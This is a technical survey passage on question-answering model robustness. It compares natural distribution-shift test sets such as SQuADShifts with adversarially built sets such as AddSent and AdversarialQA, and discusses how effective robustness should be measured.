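For the model already trained on existing datasets, extra training on Bonito's questions didn't help on any of the three sources. Training the original Mistral-7B on Bonito's questions, without the existing datasets, raised its score on Amazon from 17.5 to 72.5. But most of this gain came from learning how to do the task, and its score was still below the 77.6 of the model trained only on existing datasets.

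Training on the new prose should have helped if unfamiliar prose were the main problem, so the result is evidence against that explanation. It is not evidence against unfamiliar questions as the cause, because Bonito learned to write questions from existing datasets, and its questions about a Reddit post may resemble SQuAD's more closely than the crowdworkers' questions do. Nayak and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned what it could from SQuAD and would need a few real examples from the new source to improve.

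In *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering*, Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha (2023) tried adding variety to SQuAD's training data without using the new sources. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write a paragraph answering a SQuAD question, and a second model wrote new questions about each paragraph. Adding this material raised the F1 of RoBERTa-Base, a model closely related to BERT, from 90.4 to 92.7 on SQuAD, from 80.1 to 81.7 on Reddit and from 79.9 to 80.3 on Amazon. They describe this as greater robustness, but the gap between SQuAD and Amazon grew from 10.5 to 12.4 points. The generated paragraphs still answered encyclopedia questions, and more text of that kind doesn't seem to help the model much with reviews.

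### The remaining candidates

The drop probably isn't caused by a weakness in one model design. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested over 350 models on 16 datasets and found that, in many cases, a model's score on data like its training data was enough to determine its score on other data. The remaining possible causes are the text, the questions and the training data.

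**Informal style** could explain the drop, since models do well on edited newspaper prose and badly on posts and reviews. But these sources also differ in subject matter and in the questions people ask about them. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia et al., 2022) collected 4,340 multiple-choice questions on passages from seven sources, including children's stories, magazine articles and law school admission tests. It measured difficulty as the gap between human and model accuracy, and found that neither the source nor the readability of a passage affected the gap significantly. None of the sources was a forum or a review site, so informal writing could still widen the gap.

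Vocabulary could matter because models find answers more easily when the question repeats words from the passage. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) measures this overlap as the share of the question's words that also appear in the passage. More models answered high-overlap questions correctly than low-overlap ones, even on datasets they hadn't trained on. The greater need for world knowledge on Reddit and Amazon suggests that questions and passages there share fewer words. Miller and colleagues didn't reweight by word overlap, though it would be easy to do.

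Relying on shared words is a prediction shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut can solve with accuracy on those it can't. RoBERTa-Large's accuracy was on average about 3% lower on the questions the shortcut can't solve. That is too little to explain a loss of 10 points or more, although RoBERTa-Large relied on shortcuts less than the other models tested.

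Rare words and slang are a less convincing explanation. Fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models lie on one accuracy line even though only some of them were pretrained on Reddit posts. If unfamiliar words were the main obstacle, the models pretrained on such posts should lie above the line.

**First-person narration** can make questions harder to answer. Someone who writes "we could almost field a full baseball team" doesn't give their own name, so a crowdworker has to refer to "the author". One of the New York Times questions asks which sport the author's family could fill a team in. To answer it, a model has to connect "the author" with "we" without the help of a shared word. Such questions are probably more common for posts and reviews, which are mostly people writing about themselves. Miller and colleagues didn't test this either, but a researcher could compare models' scores on questions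 with and without words such as "author" or "reviewer", separately for each source.

**Answer length and position** affect models too. Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained only on short answers did badly on long ones, and a model trained only on answers near the start of a passage did badly on later ones. SQuAD's full training set includes all four kinds of answer, so the effect on an ordinary SQuAD model should be much smaller.

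**Character encoding and formatting** are unlikely to be the main cause. Miller and colleagues checked for unusual characters only for XLNet on newspaper articles, and didn't find the cause there. Every model in the testbed scores lower on posts and reviews, and these models split text into words in different ways, so a fault in one program's text processing wouldn't affect them all. The Reddit passages have titles joined to the text and a placeholder for links, but models lose even more on Amazon reviews, which have neither.

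To separate style from content, a researcher could rewrite Reddit posts as encyclopedia paragraphs, keeping the facts, questions and answer spans the same. If scores rose to the New-Wiki level, style would be the cause of the drop. If they stayed low, the cause would be the topics of the posts and the questions people ask about them.

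## Comparing natural test sets with adversarially built ones

Since 2017, researchers have also built SQuAD-style test sets to make models fail. Strong models outscore weak ones on both these and the natural sets, but models with similar SQuAD scores often rank differently on the two kinds of test.

### Adding a distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, kept each question and its answer and added one sentence to the end of the passage. The sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

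1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list of 26 types. In this case it is "Central Park".
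3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

This leaves up to five sentences per question. AddSent tries each of them on the model and keeps the one that gives the lowest score. A variant called AddOneSent picks one at random, so every model reads the same passages. Let $u_k(s)$ be a model's F1 on question $k$, as a fraction, when sentence $s$ follows the passage. Then

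$$\text{AddSent} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{i}\, u_k(s_k^i), \qquad \text{AddOneSent} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u_k(s_k^{r_k})$$

where $s_k^1, s_k^2, \dots$ are the approved sentences for question $k$ and $r_k$ is a random choice among them.

Jia and Liang tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. The average F1 was 75.4 on the original passages, 46.6 when AddOneSent added a sentence to the passage, and 36.4 when AddSent did. When one of their four main models answered a question correctly on the original passage but wrongly on the altered one, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

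The models seem to fail mainly because they rely on word matching. An ensemble of BiDAF models was more likely to stay correct if the question repeated a phrase from the original passage. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. A harsher attack, AddAny, adds ten words that a search program chooses to confuse the model, regardless of grammar. It cut the four main models' average score to 6.7, but users would not submit gibberish like this.

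Jia and Liang also tested people, showing each question to three crowdworkers and taking the majority answer. These answers scored 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 on AddOneSent and 79.5 on AddSent. Most of the 13-point loss on AddSent comes from taking the worst of five results. Suppose that people slip on 3% of questions for reasons unrelated to the added sentence. Over five versions of a question, the chance of at least one slip is $1 - 0.97^5$, or about 14%, so the score falls by 11 points even if the added sentences mislead nobody. Only 27.3% of people's new errors came from the added sentence. AddOneSent, on which people lost 3.4 points, is therefore the fairer comparison.

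### Writing questions until a model fails

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, kept SQuAD's passages unchanged and asked people to write harder questions. A worker writes a question and highlights the answer, and a model trained on SQuAD answers it immediately. If the F1 between the two answers is above 40, the model's answer counts as correct and the worker tries again. With this low threshold, "New York City" still counts as correct when the worker highlighted "New York". Only questions the model gets wrong go into the dataset.

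AdversarialQA combines three sets of 12,000 questions, which workers wrote separately against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF in 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa in 44.0%. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question, including training and checking workers. SQuADShifts cost roughly 45 cents per question in wages, so writing questions against a model doesn't save money.

AdversarialQA's questions share fewer words with their passages than SQuAD's do. The longest phrase shared by a question and its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the AdversarialQA set written against RoBERTa. More of AdversarialQA's questions also take background knowledge or combining several facts to answer. The Reddit and Amazon questions also take more outside knowledge than SQuAD's, so AdversarialQA could plausibly measure some of the same weaknesses as those test sets.

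For the scores below, Bartolo and colleagues trained ten new copies of each model on SQuAD and averaged the results.

| Questions written against | People (F1) | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 78.5 | 21.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| BERT | 76.9 | 17.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa | 73.7 | 16.8 | 28.9 | 26.7 |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on the questions written to fool BiDAF or BERT, but lower on those written to fool RoBERTa. A test set made of one model's failures is biased against that model, and especially against the particular copy used to build the set. The RoBERTa copy that the workers tried to fool scored 5.9 on the resulting set, about 21 points below new copies that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training questions.

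Scores on adversarially built test sets also don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. If you keep only the questions a model gets wrong, its score will be close to zero whether it normally fails on 1% of questions or 40%. The Amazon set doesn't have this problem because nobody used a model's answers to decide which questions to keep.

Each human score is the F1 of one randomly chosen crowdworker against a single reference answer. Using only one reference answer lowers scores. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD's development questions, for example, is 93.6 with several reference answers and about 86 with one. But the researchers had already discarded the 12% to 17% of questions on which none of three checkers could match the reference answer, which raises the human scores. The scores therefore aren't comparable with the 92.1 that practised readers reached on Amazon reviews. Still, the 47-point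 gap between people and RoBERTa is far too large for the scoring method to explain.

### The same models on both kinds of test

Miller and colleagues ran 93 models from their testbed on AddSent and AddOneSent. The models' scores on each test set again follow a linear trend when plotted against their SQuAD scores. For AddSent, the slope is 1.51 and $R^2$ is 0.73; on the probit scale, the slope is 0.99 and $R^2$ is 0.82. For AddOneSent, the slope is 1.48 and $R^2$ is 0.79. Models that do better on SQuAD are therefore usually better at ignoring the added sentence. On AddSent, AllenNLP BiDAF scores 35.8 and XLNet scores 76.5.

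Model scores are much more scattered around the fitted line on the adversarial sets than on the natural sets, where $R^2$ for F1 is at least 0.89. A typical model is about 6 points from the line for AddSent and 5 for AddOneSent, compared with 3 for Amazon and 1 for the New York Times. The pairs of models below have similar SQuAD scores.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | New York Times | Reddit | AddOneSent | AddSent |
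|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Tuned BERT-1seq | 93.3 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 71.2 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | 92.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 71.1 | 61.3 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.7 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| BERT-INDEPENDENT | 86.7 | 83.5 | 72.9 | 61.6 | 50.1 |
| Smarnet | 80.2 | 74.9 | 59.0 | 60.1 | 50.9 |
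| AVIQA | 80.5 | 78.1 | 67.7 | 51.3 | 39.3 |

The two BERT models differ by 0.6 points on SQuAD and by 1.7 on Amazon, but by 9.9 on AddSent. Tuned BERT-1seq does only slightly better on unfamiliar text, so the AddSent scores alone would greatly overstate its advantage there.

In the other three pairs, the model that handles the added sentence better does worse on natural text. Smarnet beats AVIQA by 11.6 points on AddSent but loses to it by 8.7 on Reddit. These pairs are hand-picked, so they show how much results on the two kinds of test can differ but don't measure how often this happens.

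XLNet shows the largest difference in ranking, placing second of 93 models on AddSent and 34th of 104 on the New York Times set. AddSent's passages come from Wikipedia, so it can't show what went wrong on newspaper text.

Reinforced Mnemonic Reader's design may explain its advantage on AddSent. Jia and Liang had noticed that two earlier Mnemonic Reader models scored about 6 points above the others on that test. They suspected the reason was a layer that compares distant parts of the passage, which could help a model gather all the evidence for the right answer. The advantage doesn't carry over to Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, where Reinforced Mnemonic Reader scores 2.8 and 5.2 points below BERT-INDEPENDENT, respectively.

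Part of the scatter could come from the tests themselves. AddSent selects the added sentence separately for each model, so two models may be tested on different passages. But AddOneSent uses the same passages for every model, and its scatter is almost as wide. The sets are also small. Several older models have exactly the scores that Jia and Liang published, so Miller and colleagues apparently used the same 1,000 questions. Each score therefore has a margin of error of about ±3 points, compared with less than ±1 on Amazon. Even ±3 points is too little to account for most of the scatter.

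AddSent also uses SQuAD's development questions, which three models in the testbed had trained on. One of these, XLNet-123++, ranks first on AddSent with 77.2, while XLNet-123 scores 68.9. Some of that 8-point advantage may come from memorized answers. One version of Common-sense Governed BERT-123, which had also trained on these questions, ranks 23rd on SQuAD and seventh on AddSent.

The difference in scatter between natural and adversarial sets is clear for F1 but smaller and less certain for exact match, where $R^2$ is 0.74 for AddSent and 0.80 for AddOneSent, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for the three natural sets outside Wikipedia. XLNet probably accounts for some of the narrowing, because it is far below the exact-match line on all three of those natural sets.

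The gap between models and people can also differ between the two kinds of test. XLNet is 3.0 points behind the crowdworkers on AddSent and 5.7 behind on AddOneSent, but 10.4 behind the practised readers on Amazon reviews. Part of the difference comes from the crowdworkers' lack of practice in SQuAD's style of answer. Even so, AddSent would have been a poor guide to how far models still had to go in 2020.

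### Training on adversarial questions

A test set that is a poor substitute for natural text could still be useful as training data if it helped a model stop relying on shortcuts. Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to every SQuAD training passage and retrained BiDAF, which raised its AddSent score from 34.8 to 70.4. They then tested the retrained model on a version of AddSent with different fake answers and the distracting sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end. It scored 39.2, only 4.9 points above the original BiDAF. The model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a few familiar fake answers.

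Questions written by people are more varied and give more mixed results. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each of their sets and on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages.

| Training questions | SQuAD F1 | Natural Questions F1 | DROP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
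| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, is the most relevant test set here. Training on the questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, raised RoBERTa's score on it by 4.1 points, while training on those written against RoBERTa lowered it by 1.2. BERT's score likewise rose by 1.6 points with the first set of questions and fell by 5.8 with the second. The large gains on DROP are weaker evidence about natural text, because DROP's question writers also worked against BiDAF.

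Bartolo and colleagues compared their questions with ones that other workers had written for Stanford years earlier, so differences between the workers could have affected the results. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this problem by randomly assigning writers to conditions. One group earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled BERT, and another for each that fooled ELECTRA, another pretrained model. A third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. The 741 writers all worked from the same set of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

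Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions from the BERT group that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the BERT group's questions, and the third came from the ordinary group. RoBERTa's F1 after training on each set was as follows.

| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: ordinary questions | Test: search queries |
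|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 71.2 | 84.8 | 55.1 |
| Random ones from the same writers | 69.8 | 87.8 | 64.9 |
| Ordinary | 65.3 | 88.9 | 62.8 |

On search queries from a version of Natural Questions, RoBERTa scored 9.8 points lower when trained only on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on a random sample of questions from the same writers. BERT lost 12.7 points and ELECTRA lost 10.9. Asking people to fool a model made little difference by itself, as RoBERTa gained 2.1 points and the other two lost about 2 each. Most of the harm therefore comes from discarding the questions that the model answered correctly.

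One likely reason is that a model trained this way sees few ordinary questions. Another is that the filter favors questions with wrong reference answers. If a writer highlights the wrong words, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the faulty question is kept. Suppose that 5% of questions have a wrong reference answer and that workers beat the model on 44% of attempts. If the model never matches a wrong reference answer, about 11% of the questions kept will have one. Both research teams had other people check a sample or all of the test questions, but neither could check every training question.

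Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on twelve datasets from the 2019 competition. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse on these datasets than models trained on ordinary questions, but usually did better on the AdversarialQA test questions. Adding the new questions to 23,100 of the original training questions removed the harm but did not improve results on the search queries. RoBERTa scored 80.5 without the new questions and between 80.0 and 80.4 with any of the three additions.

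None of these experiments used the posts and reviews in SQuADShifts. For natural text in general, the randomised study is the better evidence, and it gives little reason to expect adversarial questions to help. Bartolo and colleagues' results leave open the possibility that questions written to fool a weak model help modestly.

### Edits from Wikipedia's own history

A researcher could also use Wikipedia's revision history to replace a SQuAD passage with a later version of the same paragraph, keeping the question if the new version still contains the answer. The editors were trying to improve the article, not to defeat a model, so the new text is as natural as a newspaper article. As in AddSent, however, each question appears with two versions of its passage, so any change in the score must come from the edit, whereas on SQuADShifts it can also come from the new questions.

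How the researcher selects the edits determines whether such a test is natural or adversarial. Many edits only correct a spelling or add a link, so a random sample of them would probably change scores very little. Keeping only the edits that turn a model's right answer into a wrong one would make the test adversarial, even though the text is genuine, and the low score would be partly due to the selection. New copies of the same model might then score much higher, as they did on AdversarialQA. To estimate how much real edits affect scores, a researcher would have to keep every edit that leaves the question answerable, including those that make it easier.

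### Which test sets track reliance on shortcuts

A test set can also be useful if it shows which models rely on prediction shortcuts, whatever its text is like. Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten SQuAD-trained models in two ways to find out which datasets do this. One ranking used the models' exact-match scores on a dataset. The other used their average loss of accuracy on SQuAD questions that these five shortcuts can't solve:

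- choosing an answer close to words from the question
- choosing the first name, date or other entity of the type the question asks for
- matching rare words between question and answer
- choosing an answer that contains words from the question
- preferring answers of a certain length

In the table, Kendall's $\tau$ is high if the models that score better on a dataset also rely less on shortcuts. The number of model pairs that these two rankings put in opposite order is approximate and out of 45. The last column gives the average loss of accuracy for RoBERTa-Large after training on that dataset, again on SQuAD questions that the shortcuts can't solve.

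| Dataset | $\tau$ with shortcut ranking | Pairs in opposite order | Shortcut loss after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 6 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD development set | 0.70 | 7 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 17 | 16.21 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 20 | 3.22 |

Elsewhere in their paper, Štefánik and colleagues give slightly higher values for TriviaQA (0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.78). They credit AdversarialQA to Jia and Liang at one point, but the scores fit the questions of Bartolo and colleagues. RoBERTa-Large has an exact match of 33.8 on AdversarialQA, close to the 32.1 that Bartolo and colleagues' SQuAD-trained RoBERTa averages over their three sets.

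The adversarial set is no better at identifying shortcut-reliant models than TriviaQA or NewsQA, whose creators didn't write questions to defeat a model. The differences among the three are too small to matter. Even SQuAD's own development set is only one to three pairs behind them, but it has an advantage because the researchers also used it to measure the shortcuts.

SearchQA and Natural Questions are clearly worse. With ten models, two unrelated rankings would often have a $\tau$ as high as SearchQA's 0.25. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the passages is responsible. SearchQA's passages contain markers between separate pieces of text, and those in Natural Questions contain in-text references, so a model's score may depend largely on how well it handles these features.

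Even a dataset with a high $\tau$ can rank the wrong model first. T5-Large, a text-generating model from Google, ranks first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, although three other models relied less on shortcuts. $\tau$ also varies widely between shortcuts, which the average doesn't show. For the distance between the answer and the question's words, it is between 0.72 and 0.82 on the four datasets at the top of the table, but for answer length it doesn't exceed 0.29 on any dataset.

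A good test set may be a poor training set. RoBERTa-Large relied on shortcuts almost five times as much after training on TriviaQA as after training on SQuAD. Training on AdversarialQA reduced the average loss only from 3.17% to 2.79%, which is consistent with Kaushik and colleagues' finding of little or no benefit on natural questions.

Štefánik and colleagues did not include SQuADShifts, so their study can't show whether a good score on Reddit posts or Amazon reviews goes with less reliance on shortcuts. SQuADShifts passages lack the separators that may distort SearchQA, and the questions follow SQuAD's protocol, so the dataset might indicate reliance on shortcuts about as well as NewsQA does. But a model could rank low on posts and reviews without relying on any of the five shortcuts.

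## Judging whether a training method makes a model more robust

Suppose a new training method raises a model's F1 on Amazon reviews from 80 to 84. If its SQuAD score also rises from 92 to 94, the gain on reviews is no more than the trend line predicts from the SQuAD gain. The model is better at answering questions but no more robust. To demonstrate greater robustness, a researcher has to show that the model scores higher on the new text than other models with the same SQuAD score.

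### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is the distance between a model's score on the new set and the trend line's prediction. Rohan Taori and colleagues set out the measure for image classifiers in 2020, and Awadalla and colleagues applied it to question answering in 2022. Let $x_f$ be model $f$'s SQuAD score and $y_f$ its score on the new set, both as fractions. Let $a$ and $b$ be the slope and intercept of a probit line fitted to a group of baseline models. Then

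$$\rho(f) = 100\left[\,y_f - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(x_f) + b\big)\right]$$

A value of 3 means the model scores 3 F1 points above what the line predicts from its SQuAD score. A model on the line has a value of 0, however high its scores are.

A higher score on changed text isn't enough to show that a model has become more robust, as the results in *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) illustrate. The paper proposes a form of adversarial training for models in which fine-tuning changes only a small share of the weights. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained model from Microsoft, on 500 SQuAD examples. Their method raised its F1 from 66.2 to 68.6 on text with deleted characters and from 63.9 to 66.3 on text with deleted words. But F1 on clean text also rose, from 69.8 to 72.2. All three gains are 2.4 points, so the deletions lower F1 by as much as they did before.

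The paper has a more convincing result on TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets. A version of the method raised a small Llama model's F1 by 1.7 points on clean text, 7.4 points on text with keyboard errors and 14.4 points on text with Cyrillic characters. Larger gains on noisy text than on clean text are the pattern to look for, though the noise here is artificial and may be a poor guide to natural shifts.

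A method can raise the score on a new test set while lowering effective robustness. Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha added generated training data to SQuAD, which raised RoBERTa-Base's score by 2.3 points on SQuAD but only 0.4 on Amazon reviews. Given the 2020 testbed's probit slope of 0.95, the Amazon score should have risen by about 3.7 points, so effective robustness fell by more than 3 points.

### Delphi and other models trained on six datasets

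In 2020 Miller and colleagues tested whether more varied training data makes models more robust. They ran five systems from the 2019 competition, all trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The other entries weren't public or didn't run on CodaLab. The strongest system, Delphi by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, scored 94.7 on SQuAD and 87.7 on Amazon reviews.

The probit line through AllenNLP BiDAF and BERT-Large Baseline, with its slope of 1.01 and intercept of −0.596, gives a rough baseline:

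1. Delphi's SQuAD score becomes $\Phi^{-1}(0.947) = 1.616$.
2. The line gives $1.01 \times 1.616 - 0.596 \approx 1.036$ for Amazon.
3. Converting back, $\Phi(1.036) = 0.850$, a predicted F1 of 85.0.
4. Delphi's effective robustness is 87.7 − 85.0 = 2.7 points.

A straight line fitted to the whole testbed's raw scores predicts only about 81, which would make the gain nearly 7 points. More than half of that gain would come from fitting a straight line to a curved trend.

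| Model | SQuAD | New-Wiki | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon | Points above the two-model line on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 94.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 3 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | 93.4 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 1 |
| Bert-Large+Adv. Train | 88.6 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 76.8 | 76.0 | 3 |
| HierAtt | 87.8 | 86.8 | 86.1 | 77.4 | 75.7 | 4 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune | 87.7 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 4 |

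Delphi can be compared directly with a model of equal strength, without using the line. SpanBERT, trained only on SQuAD's questions, scores 94.6 on SQuAD, almost the same as Delphi. Delphi is level with SpanBERT on New-Wiki and ahead by 1.0 point on the New York Times set, 2.6 on Reddit and 2.9 on Amazon. Reddit and Amazon are also the sets where SQuAD models lose most, and Delphi is still more than 4 points behind the human readers on both.

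The Reddit result is better evidence than the Amazon result that the extra datasets helped Delphi. XLNet-123++ was trained on SQuAD's development questions, but its description mentions no other question-answering dataset. On Amazon it scores 87.2, and its margin of error overlaps with Delphi's. On Reddit it scores 84.8, more than 3 points below Delphi. The two models may differ in more than their training data, so the extra datasets may not account for the whole gap.

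Miller and colleagues concluded that many of the models trained on more data showed little or no improvement in robustness. BERT-cased-whole-word is a good example. It scores nearly the same on SQuAD as Tuned BERT-1seq, a SQuAD model, and only 0.4 points higher on Amazon, though it scores 1.8 points higher on Reddit.

The three weaker models in the table are at least as far above the two-model line as Delphi, but they score only 75 or 76 on reviews. BERT-Large Baseline scores 80.8 after training on SQuAD, so it is still the better choice for anyone who needs answers from reviews. Training on several datasets can leave a model less fitted to SQuAD, which lowers its SQuAD score and therefore the review score that the line predicts. A useful method should raise both effective robustness and the score on the new text.

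### Which models belong in the baseline

The estimates for the three weaker models also depend heavily on what you compare them with. Two systems trained for SQuAD score similarly on it, BERT-Compound-DSS at 88.0 and the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader ensemble at 88.5.

| Model | SQuAD | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Compound-DSS | 88.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader (ensemble) | 88.5 | 74.2 | 70.1 |
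| HierAtt | 87.8 | 77.4 | 75.7 |

BERT-Compound-DSS scores 4.1 points higher than the ensemble on Amazon but only 1.2 points higher on Reddit. HierAtt's gain on Amazon is 1.5 points if the baseline is BERT-Compound-DSS and 5.6 if it is the ensemble. On Reddit, the gain is 2.0 points over BERT-Compound-DSS and 3.2 over the ensemble.

Reinforced Mnemonic Reader predates BERT, and BERT's pretraining on a large body of text may explain part of the difference on reviews. Other 2018 systems with similar SQuAD scores are also weak on reviews. The AttentionReader+ ensemble scores 88.2 on SQuAD and 71.3 on Amazon, and the May version of MARS scores 88.9 and 71.4. A trend line fitted to both pre-BERT and BERT models lies between the two groups, so a BERT model could be above the line without any special training.

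A line fitted to a mixed testbed is more useful for finding unusual models than for explaining them, because it can't separate the effect of a training method from that of the pretrained network. To judge a training method, a researcher should therefore start from one pretrained network and compare versions trained with and without the method.

### The 2022 study of 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing over 350 models on 16 datasets. The models have 11 million to 175 billion weights and are all transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and GPT. All learned the task from SQuAD's training questions except the zero-shot models, which see no solved examples. The main plot has F1 on SQuAD's development set on the horizontal axis and average F1 on the other 15 datasets on the vertical axis. Those 15 are the four SQuADShifts sets and 11 sets from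 the 2019 competition.

Both axes use a logit scale, which places a score $p$ at $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Like the probit scale, it makes the trend nearly straight. The baseline is the line through the fully fine-tuned models, whose developers trained every weight on the whole SQuAD training set.

| What differed between models | Examples | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | BERT, T5, GPT-2 | No difference after fine-tuning with a span-marking layer |
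| Size | BERT and GPT-2 in several sizes | No strong relationship |
| Share of weights changed | Adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA | No noticeable difference |
| Training designed for robustness | RXF, FreeLB | No noticeable gain |
| Few training examples, span-marking layer | 16 to 1,024 examples | Close to the baseline |
| Few training examples, generated answers | 16 to 1,024 examples | Higher |
| No change to the weights | Zero-shot and in-context learning | Higher |

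The architecture comparison covers models that read the whole passage at once, models that generate text word by word, and models that combine the two designs. These models had learned from different text before they were trained on SQuAD, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of architecture. The size comparison avoids this problem because it is made separately for BERT and GPT-2.

LoRA and similar methods freeze most of a network and train a small number of existing or added weights. They made no noticeable difference to robustness in the 2022 tests, although it was reasonable to expect them to preserve more of what a model had learned before SQuAD, and earlier work had suggested that they might. RXF and FreeLB slightly disturb the numbers that represent the input during training, so that the model learns to give stable answers. They didn't help either, perhaps because resistance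 to tiny disturbances has little to do with answering questions about Reddit posts. Their developers had compared them with only a few models and hadn't tested them extensively on question answering.

Zero-shot models, and in-context models that saw one or four solved examples in the prompt, were clearly above the line, but they weren't better at unfamiliar questions than the best fine-tuned models. The best model on SQuAD scored over 10 points higher there than the best in-context model, and the two had about the same average on the other 15 datasets. The in-context model was more robust mainly in the sense that its score fell less from a lower starting point.

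Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model how long SQuAD answers usually are and which words they include. Some of this helps only on SQuAD, so it raises the SQuAD score on the horizontal axis but not the score on the vertical axis. A zero-shot model gets no such help, so one would expect it to be above the line even if it were no better at reading comprehension.

The experiments with few training examples support this explanation. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples, doubling the number each time. SQuAD scores rose with more examples, while effective robustness fell. A model's score on other datasets can keep rising while its distance from the line shrinks, so this fall isn't a reason to stop at 16 examples. The two GPT models were also more robust than the other models trained on few examples, but they were larger than all of them,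 so the study doesn't show whether size or design was responsible.

Training a model to generate its answer also preserved some robustness. In this method, which Awadalla and colleagues call prompt fine-tuning, the model learns to write the answer with its existing weights instead of marking it with a new span layer. This is closer to its pretraining task, which may be why it loses less robustness.

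Shortening the test passages probably put in-context learning at a disadvantage. The researchers cut each passage to 200 tokens to save space in the prompt. Most SQuAD passages fit within that limit, but DuoRC's are several times as long, so the cut must have removed many of the answers. In-context models may therefore have been even more robust than the averages suggest.

### Does needing fewer examples make a model robust?

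If training on SQuAD makes a model too specialised, a model that needs fewer SQuAD questions to reach a given score might be more robust. Liu, Kumar and colleagues tested this idea on question answering and two other language tasks in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022).

Two models rarely have the same SQuAD score, so the researchers trained each one on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results. Suppose a model scores 78 on SQuAD and 60 on Reddit after training on one sample, and 82 and 66 after training on a larger one. At a SQuAD score of 80, its estimated Reddit score is 63. Subtracting another model's estimated Reddit score at the same SQuAD score gives the difference in robustness. The researchers also tuned the training settings for each model and sample size, so that poor settings wouldn't put one model at a disadvantage.

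For question answering, the tests included all four SQuADShifts sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. One experiment compared five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24, and another compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Larger models and more pretraining text both reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given score, but neither made models more robust on average.

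This agrees with what Awadalla and colleagues found about size, and it limits how their results with few examples can be interpreted. The larger BERT models needed fewer SQuAD questions to reach the same score but were no more robust at that score, so seeing less of SQuAD doesn't in itself make a model more robust.

Results on a single test set can differ from the average across test sets. RoBERTa models pretrained on more text did better on BioASQ than their SQuAD scores predicted, although the average didn't change. In sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a review is positive or negative, larger models were more robust on average. But when Liu and colleagues trained models on single sentences and tested them on whole film reviews, the larger models were less robust. They scored higher than smaller models on sentences but about the same on whole reviews, apparently because size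 didn't help with longer texts.

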